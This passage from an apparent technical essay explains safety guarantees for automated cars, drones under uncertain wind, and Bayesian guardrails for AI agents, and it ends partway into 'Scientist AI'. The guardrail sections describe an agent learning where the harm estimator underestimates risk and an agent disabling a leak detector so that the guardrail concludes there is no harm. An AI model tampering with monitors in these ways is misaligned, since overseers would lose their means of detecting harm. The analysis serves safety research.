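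Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches on green. The car may drive as if the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and has met its specification.

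The fifth rule makes this less harsh. If another road user breaks the rules, the car must take evasive action, provided it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The car plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other road user will keep their present acceleration until they stop. This assumption predicts their behaviour rather than bounding it, so the manoeuvre may fail if they do something else.

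A guarantee about blame also does little to protect the driver behind. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that proper responses can be quite harsh. A car that braked hard whenever someone cut in might be hit from behind more often, though the other driver would be at fault each time. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up by the inventors of RSS, extends the proofs to smoother braking, which partly answers the complaint about harshness, and proposes the system for human drivers too. But its promise to eliminate accidents still depends on everyone complying, and drivers would be able to switch the system off.

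Blame also depends on how one models a proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a car helps other road users by departing from its proper response. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous encounters and replaces the tested car's response with that of a reference model to check who was responsible. Its main reference model brakes by degrees, which is closer to how people brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. It uses RSS as one of two further checks so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single model.

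### When other drivers adapt

The limits must hold in the traffic that exists after the automated cars arrive. Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, drivers who hear a forecast of a traffic jam can take another route and prevent the jam.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on simulators. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator gives the right accident rate for one driving policy. They then install a new policy that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not include this reaction, even though it was accurate for the old policy. The same objection applies to RSS if engineers measure its limits in traffic that contains no automated cars.

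Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that people will drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. A gap of 102.75 metres, for instance, leaves plenty of room to cut in. If drivers do this once an hour and the automated car takes 25 seconds each time to drop back to a safe distance, it spends 0.7 per cent of the time too close to the car ahead. If drivers learn that the car always gives way and begin to cut in every five minutes, the share rises to 8.3 per cent. Engineers might respond by increasing the minimum distance, but the longer gap could attract still more drivers.

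Let M be the set of behaviours the model allows, π a policy certified under M, and W(π) the set of behaviours people show once π is on the road. The guarantee holds only if W(π) ⊆ M. Engineers who measure behaviour before deployment can establish at most that W(π₀) ⊆ M, where π₀ is whatever was driving at the time. If they measure again, revise M and certify a new policy, people may adapt again, and this process is not guaranteed to converge.

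A set of allowed behaviours is less fragile than a forecast, though. Drivers can brake twice as often as before without affecting the proof, as long as nobody exceeds B. Limits set by tyres and brakes are the safest kind, because drivers can't exceed them by changing their habits. Even these limits can change, because, as Koopman and colleagues note, owners can fit better brakes or tyres.

Limits based on how people usually behave are more doubtful. In one of the RSS examples, a person standing in a residential street needs only 50 centimetres of clearance, because the model assumes that they will speed up for half a second at most and then stop. A child chasing a ball breaks this assumption. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always brake might break it more often, or they might trust the cars and stay calmer, and only observation after deployment can show which.

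### The car as part of its own world

In the formula, ρ, a and b describe the automated car, so the car is part of its own world model. Errors about the automated car can matter more than errors about the driver ahead. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance rises from 102.75 to 145.4 metres. This increase is almost four times the one caused by the front car braking at 10 m/s². A car that kept the shorter distance could hit a stationary car at 58 km/h. Koopman and colleagues say that overheating, water, cold tyres and wear could weaken braking, and suggest that the car apply its brakes occasionally to test them.

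The response time also depends on the car's computer. An extra tenth of a second adds 4.8 metres in the worked example, so a larger neural network may need a new certificate even if it makes the same decisions. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to driving services that run partly outside the car, where the response time would have to include communication delays.

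Sensors supply the distance and speeds. If the distance reading can be 2 metres too long, the rear car must keep another 2 metres. If the speed reading for the front car can be 1 m/s too high, the rear car needs another 3.7 metres. No margin helps with a car that the sensors miss, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separately require at least two independent systems that can detect any object.

RSS assumes that the car's hardware and software work without errors. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers such failures, but a hardware fault can still defeat the rule. Suppose the car is 40 metres behind another and stores the distance as 4,000 centimetres. If a fault changes one particular binary digit from 0 to 1, the number becomes 12,192. The car then correctly computes that 121.92 metres is a safe distance and does not brake.

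The system's own activity can also cause faults. In some memory chips, repeated access to certain cells disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring cells and can change the values stored there. The usual mathematical model of a program assumes that reading one value leaves the others unchanged, so a proof based on that model doesn't cover this effect. Computation can also affect the world through heat, power use and timing, and a verifier that must approve every output of an AI system controls these channels only if the world model counts them as outputs.

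Engineers can include such effects as further nondeterminism, but a model in which any stored value may change at any time would rule out every useful controller. They need a narrower assumption, such as that at most one of three computers gives a wrong result at a time, so the car can follow the majority. Someone then has to justify this limit, as with the limit on the driver's braking. Three identical computers running the same program on the same inputs may well fail together.

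## Proving a drone safe under a whole set of wind models

A limit on a driver's braking defines what braking is possible, but not how likely it is. Engineers can usually estimate probabilities for wind, because they can record gusts and count them. But a limited number of recordings leaves these estimates uncertain, and if a proof treats them as exact, engineers may accept an unsafe controller. They can avoid this by proving that the drone meets the specification under every wind model that fits the recordings.

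In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guarantee can refer to one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. If it refers to a set, the specification has to hold under every model in the set, so the guarantee is only as strong as it would be for the least favourable model alone.

### Two legs and a target of 0.75

Suppose a delivery drone has to complete two legs of a flight, and the specification requires a probability of at least 0.75 that it completes both. If a single wind model gives each leg a success probability of 0.9, the drone completes both with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which meets the specification.

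Now suppose the test flights show only that the probability for a leg lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The worst model in this set gives 0.85² = 0.7225, so the mission fails the check. More test flights narrow the interval to between 0.88 and 0.92. The worst case is now 0.88² = 0.7744, so the mission passes. It passes because the engineers can now rule out the models that made it fail, not because the drone is any safer.

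Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. If a drone succeeds in a fraction f of N independent test flights, then with confidence 1 − β the true probability lies within ε of f, where

ε = √(ln(2/β) / 2N).

For 99 per cent confidence and f = 0.9, the wider interval takes 1,060 test flights and the narrower one 6,623. The mission only needs a lower limit of √0.75 = 0.866 for each leg to pass, which takes about 2,300 flights.

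### From open air to a finite model

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to a simulated drone in turbulence. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) is an extended version. The drone must have at least a 0.75 probability of reaching a goal zone within 64 time steps without entering any obstacle.

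Six numbers describe the drone's state: its position and velocity in each of three directions. In one direction, with position p, velocity v and a control input u between −4 and 4, the equations are:

p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k + ½u_k + gust,  v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k + gust

The two gust terms are the effects of turbulence on position and velocity. The bell-shaped Gaussian distribution that engineers often assume for such disturbances describes turbulence poorly. Badings and colleagues generated the gusts with a standard turbulence model but gave their planner only samples, not the formula behind them.

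A computer can't examine infinitely many positions and velocities, so the method divides them into 25,515 regions. Anything outside these regions counts as failure. Each action aims for the centre of a region. The controller computes the input that would take the drone there in still air, so only gusts can push it off target. The chance of ending up in each region therefore depends on the target, but not on where in its current region the drone started, so the planner can treat each region as a single state without losing any information about these probabilities.

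An action is available in a region only if the drone has enough power to reach the target from every point in that region. Three control inputs can't set six numbers in one time step, so each move covers two steps, and the mission has 32 moves.

The finite model leaves out many things the real drone could do, such as aiming between two centres. This is harmless because removing options can only lower the best success probability the planner finds. Leaving out something the wind could do would be dangerous because it could make that probability too high.

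### From gusts to intervals

The planner adds each of N recorded gusts to a target point and counts how often the drone would land in each region. The simplest estimate of a landing probability is the fraction of samples that fall in the region. Badings and colleagues compute an interval instead, which contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − β. If N_out samples land outside the region, the lower limit p is the solution of

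β/2N = Σ C(N, i) (1 − p)^i p^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to N_out,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. A similar equation gives the upper limit. Neither equation assumes anything about the shape of the gusts' distribution.

If all N samples land in the region, the sum has just one term, p^N, and the lower limit is (β/(2N))^(1/N). With 100 samples and β = 0.01, the interval runs from 0.906 to 1, whereas the simple estimate would be 1. With 3,200 samples, the interval runs from 0.996 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of only 0.837 for the 100 samples. Badings and colleagues found that their intervals were much tighter than Hoeffding's for probabilities near 0 or 1, and slightly wider for those near 0.5.

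### Finding the best worst case

An interval Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one in that each possible next state has an interval in place of a known probability. It represents a set 𝒫 of ordinary processes, one for every choice of probabilities that stay inside their intervals and add up to 1. The planner looks for the policy

π\* = arg max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Pr_P^π(reach the goal within K moves and avoid the obstacles).

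For each policy π, the minimum is the policy's success probability under the least favourable process P in the set. The planner chooses the policy with the highest minimum.

Trying every policy against every process would be hopeless, so the calculation works backwards from the deadline. Let V_k(s) be the guaranteed probability of success from region s with k moves left. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in an obstacle or outside the mapped area. Everywhere else V_0 is 0, because the drone has run out of time, and for k of at least 1

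V_k(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ p(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that the intervals allow for action a in region s, and the sum covers every next region s′.

For example, suppose an action takes the drone to the goal with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, into a corridor with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and into an obstacle with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. From the corridor, the guaranteed chance of success is 0.6. In the worst case, the probability of hitting the obstacle is at its maximum, 0.15. The corridor is the next worst outcome, and its probability is 0.25, because the probability of reaching the goal directly must be at least 0.6. The action's value is therefore 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Using the midpoint of every interval would give 0.82.

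Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest success probability that any process in the set allows. Badings and colleagues accept the policy if the guaranteed value reaches the target. If even the highest value is too low, they stop, because more samples are very unlikely to help. Otherwise they collect more samples and try again. In the two-leg example, the interval from 0.85 to 0.95 gives a guaranteed value of 0.7225 and a highest value of 0.9025, so it is worth collecting more data. An interval from 0.80 to 0.86 would give at most 0.7396, so the engineers should change the drone or the mission, or perhaps use a finer grid of regions that gives the planner more moves.

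### What the simulations showed

For the drone, Badings and colleagues started with 25 gust samples and repeatedly doubled the number up to 12,800. In strong turbulence, the guaranteed probability reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples. With that many samples, the model had almost 24 million transitions, each a possible move from one region to another under some action. Updating the intervals and finding the best policy took about five and a half minutes on a 32-core computer.

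The planner sent the drone through a short, narrow passage between obstacles when turbulence was weak, and along a longer route with more room when turbulence was strong.

They also ran the planner with simple estimates in place of intervals, and tested the policies from both versions in 10,000 simulated flights each. The policies based on simple estimates succeeded much less often than predicted, while those based on intervals always succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

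Part of the reason is probably that a planner picks the option that looks best, and with little data that option often just got lucky in testing. Suppose ten routes each have a true success probability of 0.7, and engineers test each route 25 times. The best-looking route will typically have an estimated success probability of about 0.84. With intervals, the planner judges each route by the lower limit on its success probability, which allows for this kind of luck.

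The published figures for a different task, in which one spacecraft docks with another, show how the guarantee depends on the amount of data:

| Noise samples | Guaranteed, normal noise | Simulated, normal noise | Guaranteed, ten times the noise variance | Simulated, ten times the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
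| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

With strong noise, the extra data more than tripled the guaranteed probability but hardly changed how often the spacecraft docked, so most of the early shortfall in the guarantee came from ignorance about the noise. Badings and colleagues also ran the task with an existing method that plans directly from samples and has no confidence guarantee. With strong noise, its predicted probability of success was 0.40, but the actual probability was 0.19. The comparison isn't entirely fair to that method's planning, because it fixes all its commands in advance and can't react to disturbances, but a safety argument based on its prediction would have been badly wrong.

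Guarantees can be about as strong when the noise distribution is unknown. Badings and colleagues compared their sampling method with StocHy, a tool that needs the exact distribution, on the task of heating a room to a set temperature. The two gave similar guarantees, though the sampling method's were slightly higher near the target temperature and slightly lower at the edges of the range.

### How firm is the drone's 0.75?

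The guarantee for the drone is weaker than it looks, because Badings and colleagues set the confidence at 99 per cent for each interval separately. A policy's guarantee can rely on many intervals, and the chance that at least one is wrong may be much higher than 1 per cent. Their theorem limits this chance to β, here 0.01, times the number of distinct intervals. The drone has at least one interval for each of its 25,515 actions, so the limit is at least 255. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no overall confidence for the drone. The simulated flights suggest that the 0.75 holds, but they don't prove it.

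The remedy is to use a much smaller β. In a harder task added to the 2023 version, a satellite approaches another while avoiding a third. Badings and colleagues wanted 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, which had about 6.4 million distinct intervals, so they set β to 0.05 divided by that number, or 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. The required sample size grows only logarithmically as β shrinks. By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval of the same width takes about 3.7 times as many samples as it does at β = 0.01. The satellite's guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, and it succeeded in 74 per cent of simulated runs.

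Another weakness is that Badings and colleagues assign a probability of exactly zero to regions where no sample lands, although their own formula for the upper limit would allow up to 0.0042 with 3,200 samples. If the drone had a 0.0042 chance of hitting an obstacle on each of its 32 moves, the total risk would be about 0.13, roughly half the 0.25 chance of failure that the specification allows.

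The drone's model had 9.5 million transitions with 25 samples and 24 million with 12,800, so the smaller sample missed at least 60 per cent of the transitions that the gusts could cause. Without zero probabilities, every action could lead to every region and the model would have about 31 billion transitions, so the zeros presumably keep it manageable.

### Accurate without being exact

A set of models that contains the true one is a sound overapproximation of the real system. If P₀ is the true model and belongs to 𝒫, then for every policy π

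min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Pr_P^π(success) ≤ Pr_{P₀}^π(success),

because a minimum over a set can't be greater than the value for one of its members. The set may contain any number of false models as well. They can lower the guaranteed probability, but they can't make the guarantee false. The zeros are a problem because they can remove the true model from the set.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accuracy from exactness. Suppose the true probability of completing a leg is 0.89. The interval from 0.88 to 0.92 is accurate because it contains the true value, but it is not exact. The estimate 0.90 is exact but inaccurate, so a mission of two such legs that required a 0.81 chance of success would pass on the estimate, although its real chance was about 0.792.

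The post's example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as the post acknowledges, the springs came with no certified limit on their error. Without such a limit, the model can't support a proof. To make the model sound, the engineers would need to bound how far a real bounce can differ from the simulated one, and then include every bounce within that bound.

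### The price of a larger set

A larger set is more likely to contain the true model but gives a weaker guarantee, and the loss grows with mission length. With an interval from 0.88 to 0.92, the guarantee for two legs is 0.7744, slightly below the 0.81 from the estimate of 0.9. For ten legs, the guarantee is 0.28, compared with 0.35 from the estimate. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee is 0 for any mission.

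The worst case can also combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose the drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.95 if the wind is behind the drone and 0.85 if the wind is against it. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone has one leg of each kind, so the mission succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 and meets the target of 0.75. But taking the worst wind separately for each leg means a headwind both ways, which gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, below the target.

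An interval Markov decision process has the same feature. The drone's landing probabilities all come from a single unknown distribution of gusts, yet the calculation uses the worst probabilities separately for each region and action, and again at each move. This may explain part of the gap between the satellite's guaranteed 0.56 and its simulated 0.74. Badings and colleagues note that the calculation would be intractable if it didn't treat the choices as independent.

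Whether this is too pessimistic depends on what the engineers know about the wind. If the wind can turn while the drone is unloading, the drone may face a headwind both ways, and 0.7225 is the right answer. The engineers can justify the higher figure only if they have good reason to believe the wind stays the same.

Larger problems also need much larger models. With 3,200 samples, the satellite's model had 158,125 regions and 339 million transitions. With 20,000 samples, it had 560 million transitions, too many for a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Badings and colleagues solved this case by merging regions with similar guaranteed probabilities at each move and giving each merged group the lowest value among its members. This keeps the guarantee valid but slightly lowers the guaranteed probability.

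Merging reduces the computation needed to find a policy, but someone still has to build the grid. Halving the width of the regions in all six dimensions would multiply their number by 2⁶ = 64. In the worst case, the number of possible transitions grows in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of regions. With one action per region, it would rise by a factor of 64³, or about 262,000. The method suits systems that a handful of variables can describe. A model of a hospital or an electricity market would be far larger than any model in these experiments.

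### What more samples cannot fix

The intervals cover only uncertainty about the gusts. The planning method assumes that the drone's equations, including its mass, are exactly right and that the controller always has the drone's exact position and velocity. If a parcel makes the drone heavier, so that a command changes its speed by only 90 per cent of the intended amount, a full-power command of 4 units falls short by 0.4. The drone no longer lands at the target plus a gust, so the landing probabilities computed on that basis are wrong however many gusts the engineers record. Badings and colleagues have since worked on including such uncertainty in the set of models.

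The guarantee also applies only at the end of each move. Each move covers two time steps, so the drone could pass through the corner of an obstacle during a move without violating the specification in the model. Bak and Tran's analysis of aircraft had a similar gap between checks.

The statistics also require that the gusts are independent and that their distribution stays the same. Badings and colleagues call a fixed distribution a questionable assumption in practice, and leave open how much of the guarantee would hold if the distribution changed by a limited amount. Their simulated flights can't settle this, because they use the same equations and kind of turbulence as the planner's samples. The flights test the statistics well, but they don't test whether the model matches real weather. For instance, a drone that planned for weak turbulence would choose the narrow passage, which is too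 risky if the turbulence becomes strong.

Collecting more data can make this problem worse. Suppose the engineers in the two-leg example make all their test flights in summer, and the probability of completing a leg falls to 0.86 in winter. The first interval, from 0.85 to 0.95, still contains the winter value, so its guarantee of 0.7225 remains true, but the narrower interval, from 0.88 to 0.92, excludes it. With the narrower interval, the mission passes with a guarantee of 0.7744, although its real chance of success in winter is 0.7396, below the required 0.75.

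## Weighing world models by probability in a Bayesian guardrail

The drone's planner had to allow for every wind model in its set, giving those that barely fitted the recordings as much weight as those that fitted well. A Bayesian guardrail instead gives each world model a probability and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what such a guardrail can guarantee about an AI agent's actions.

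They call each candidate world model a theory. Before any observations, a theory τ has a prior probability P(τ). After observations D, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P_τ(D),

where P_τ(D) is the probability of those observations if τ is true. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation. The guardrail combines all this into one estimate of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the estimate should rarely be lower than the harm probability under the true theory.

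### Three theories about a pipe

Suppose an AI system proposes to run the storage tank's pump above its rated speed for an hour. The harm to avoid is a burst outlet pipe, and the owner's limit on the probability of that harm is 0.01. Given the evidence so far, the probability is 0.90 that the pipe is sound, 0.09 that it is corroded and 0.01 that it has a cracked weld. The chance of a burst is 0.001 if the pipe is sound, 0.02 if it is corroded and 0.6 if it has a cracked weld.

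| Rule | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.006 = 0.0087 | Allow |
| Worst theory with a probability of at least 0.05 | 0.02 | Block |
| Worst theory of all | 0.6 | Block |

The average is the right figure for an owner who has many such pipes and trusts the probabilities. But more than two thirds of it comes from the crack theory, which has the least evidence. If that theory had a probability of 0.013 instead of 0.01, and the sound-pipe theory's probability were lower by the same amount, the average would be 0.0105 and the guardrail would block the action.

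The second rule, cautious selection, doesn't use the crack hypothesis and blocks the action only because corrosion is dangerous enough. If a corroded pipe burst with probability 0.005, cautious selection would give 0.005, which is less than the new average of 0.00735, so it isn't always the more cautious of the two rules.

A guardrail could take the worst case over all the theories, as the drone's planner did with its wind models. But a long list of theories will contain some far-fetched one in which almost any action is disastrous, so the guardrail would block nearly everything.

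### Independent observations

Bengio and colleagues' first result is for observations that are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its harm probability, selects the theory τ̃ with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. If the true theory τ\* has a non-zero prior, then with probability 1 there comes a time after which

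P(harm | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

always holds, where x is the situation together with the proposed action.

The proof has two steps. First, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one, because on average each observation favours it over any rival that makes different predictions. Suppose a pressure test shows a dip 20 per cent of the time if the weld is cracked and 10 per cent of the time if the pipe is sound. If the weld really is cracked, each test adds on average

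0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of a crack over a sound pipe. Those odds start at 1 to 90, so the crack theory needs about 100 tests to draw level.

The second step compares the selected theory with the true theory. The selected theory's product is at least as large and its posterior probability is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as large.

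In the pipe example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so the rule selects the crack, with an estimate of 0.6. This equals the full worst case here, but the two can differ. If the crack had a probability of 0.001, its product would be 0.0006 and the rule would select corrosion, with an estimate of 0.02. For a cracked pipe, this would be thirty times too low. More tests would eventually correct the error, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed before anyone can rely on the guardrail.

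### Observations that depend on earlier ones

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent. When they aren't, the true theory may never become the most probable one. But Bengio and colleagues show that its probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The chance that it ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ.

The proof uses W = 1/P(τ\* | D), which never rises on average when the true theory generates the observations. Suppose a coin is fair, but under a rival theory with the same prior it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. W starts at 2. Heads makes the true theory less probable and raises W to 2.6, while tails lowers W to 1.4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, the chance that W ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k.

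The guardrail can use this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. In that case, the true probability of harm from any action at any time is at most the highest harm probability under any kept theory.

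With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the theories that the pipe is sound and that it is corroded, and the estimate is 0.02, the same as under cautious selection. Confidence in this estimate depends on the priors. If each of the three theories started with a prior of 1/3, δ must be more than 0.15, so the confidence is just under 85 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0033. The guardrail then also keeps the theory that the pipe is cracked, and the estimate rises to 0.6.

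Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't need the kept set. It is the largest product divided by δP(τ\*). For 99 per cent confidence in the pipe example, this gives 0.006/0.0033 = 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The limit on how far the true theory's probability can fall is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory has only one rival, and the two differ only on the first observation, an event that has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under the rival. If the event happens, the true theory loses most of its probability, and no later evidence can restore it.

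The kept set also depends on how finely the owner divides the theories. If the owner split corrosion into two equally likely kinds, each with probability 0.045 and the same 0.02 chance of a burst, neither would pass the test for α = 0.05. The estimate would fall to 0.001 and the pump would run, although the evidence was the same. The theorem allows for this, because splitting a theory also halves its prior and so requires a smaller α. The average wouldn't change.

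### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown average rewards. Their bandit had ten arms, each with a list of ten binary digits that the agent could see. There was also a single list of ten binary digits that the agent could not see. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both had a 1, and each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory, and all were equally probable at the start.

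The bandit exploded if a single payout exceeded a threshold, set at about the average reward one would expect from the best arm. An arm whose average was 2 below the threshold exploded 2.3 per cent of the time, and one whose average was at the threshold exploded half the time. The best-paying arms were therefore the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 moves, and it ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrails compared as follows:

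| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, as a benchmark | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | None at low limits, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Kept set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejected almost every arm |
| Kept set, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions cut too many episodes short |
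| Largest product | Few | Low |

For intermediate values of α, the kept set did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer cautious selection to averaging.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory couldn't prevent explosions with a risk limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each move separately, as with the tank's shield. Over 25 moves with a risk of 0.1 each, the probability of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵ = 0.93.

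The team also measured how often the kept set's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. With 1,024 equally probable theories, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001. At larger values, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly because of fairly safe arms. For arms that actually exploded half the time, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so a good overall rate can hide failures on the actions a guardrail is meant to stop.

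### What becomes of the three parts

Bengio and colleagues present their guardrail as a version of guaranteed-safe AI, but its components differ from those in the aircraft and drone examples. The world model is a probability distribution over theories, which the system learns from data. The safety specification is a limit on the probability of a harm event. Each time the agent proposes an action, the verifier compares an estimate of that probability with the limit, as a shield does.

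More computation improves the estimate, but an early estimate isn't a valid upper limit, whereas the tank verifier's shrinking interval gives one. The guardrail has to search for a plausible theory in which the action is dangerous, and if it stops too soon, the estimate will be too low. If it has considered only the theory that the pipe is sound, the estimate is 0.001 and the guardrail lets the pump run. Further searching finds the theory that the pipe is corroded and raises the estimate to 0.02.

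### If no theory on the list is true

Both harm bounds require the true theory to have a non-zero prior. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two false theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is biased towards tails. Suppose the theories put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. After 100 tosses, one side will typically have come up ten more times than the other, which favours one of the theories by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. As the tosses continue, the probabilities swing back and forth forever, and the system is often almost certain of a false theory.

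With independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. The harm bound then applies to those theories and not to the real world. A theory could predict every pressure reading well and still be wrong about when the pipe bursts.

A non-zero prior is easy to arrange in principle by including every theory that a computer program can express. A common choice is to halve the prior for each extra binary digit in the program. But a true theory that takes 100 digits then has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 99 per cent confidence requires an α below 8 × 10⁻³³. The kept set could then include theories with almost no support, some of which would probably predict harm from any useful action. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the system examples of harmless behaviour.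 They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, because a full theory of the agent's surroundings would be too large to work with.

### If the probabilities are only approximate

A computer can calculate exact posterior probabilities for 1,024 theories, but not for every theory about a factory. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate these probabilities. This makes the guardrail fast, but the theorems assume exact probabilities, and the network's estimates will contain errors.

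A small error in the network's probabilities can greatly change the harm estimate. If the network gives corrosion a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.09 and adds the difference to the probability that the pipe is sound, corrosion falls below the cutoff of 0.05 and the harm estimate drops from 0.02 to 0.001. With the same error, the average falls only from 0.0087 to 0.00775.

The network's errors may also not be random, because an agent that looks for actions the guardrail will allow may learn where the network underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to prevent this. When Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero to develop such a guardrail, he said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

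### If "harm" changes its meaning

Taking the highest harm probability across theories makes sense only if harm means the same thing in all of them. If one theory counts any leak as harm and another counts only a burst that injures someone, a single probability limit of 0.01 can't suit both. Bengio and colleagues would let the posterior cover different readings of a written specification as well as different facts. This helps if the evidence can favour one reading over another, but pressure tests provide no evidence about which outcomes the owner considers harmful.

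A harder problem is that the system learns about harm from records. One theory might define harm as a burst pipe, and another as a burst that the leak detector records. While the detector works, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the odds between them.

Suppose the agent now finds an action that disables the detector and has a 0.3 chance of bursting the pipe. Both theories start with a probability of 0.5. The chance that no burst is recorded is 0.7 under the theory about actual bursts and 1 under the theory about recorded bursts. After nine such actions with no recorded burst, the probability of the theory about actual bursts is 0.7⁹/(1 + 0.7⁹) = 0.039, below a cutoff of 0.05. The guardrail then excludes that theory and estimates the risk of harm as zero, however many pipes have burst. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the "true" theory in its sense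 is the one that generates the data, which here is the theory about recorded bursts.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this by trying to prevent the first act of tampering. If α is small enough, both theories will very likely remain in the kept set until then. The theory about actual bursts still gives the action a harm probability of 0.3, so the guardrail blocks it. But this works only if that theory was on the list from the start and its definition of harm includes the consequences of tampering.

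### From the guardrail to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, proposes a larger system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could help researchers and serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe it as a generator of ideas combined with a neutral estimator that checks the generator's output.

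*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's most detailed account of why this should be safe. It centers on a Predictor, a neural network that learns to approximate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Two features of its training are meant to keep it honest. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor treats human writing as evidence to explain rather than as an example to imitate. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

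The guardrail in this design now uses probabilities averaged over theories instead of looking for the worst plausible theory. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, and the guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. In the pipe example, suppose the chance of a burst is 0.001 if the pump stays at its normal speed. Running it faster raises the average probability to 0.0087 and the odds almost ninefold, so a guardrail that tolerated anything less than a tenfold rise in the odds would allow it. It would also allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 0.5 to 0.8, because the odds rise only fourfold.

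The safety theorem also answers a different question from the one in 2024. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

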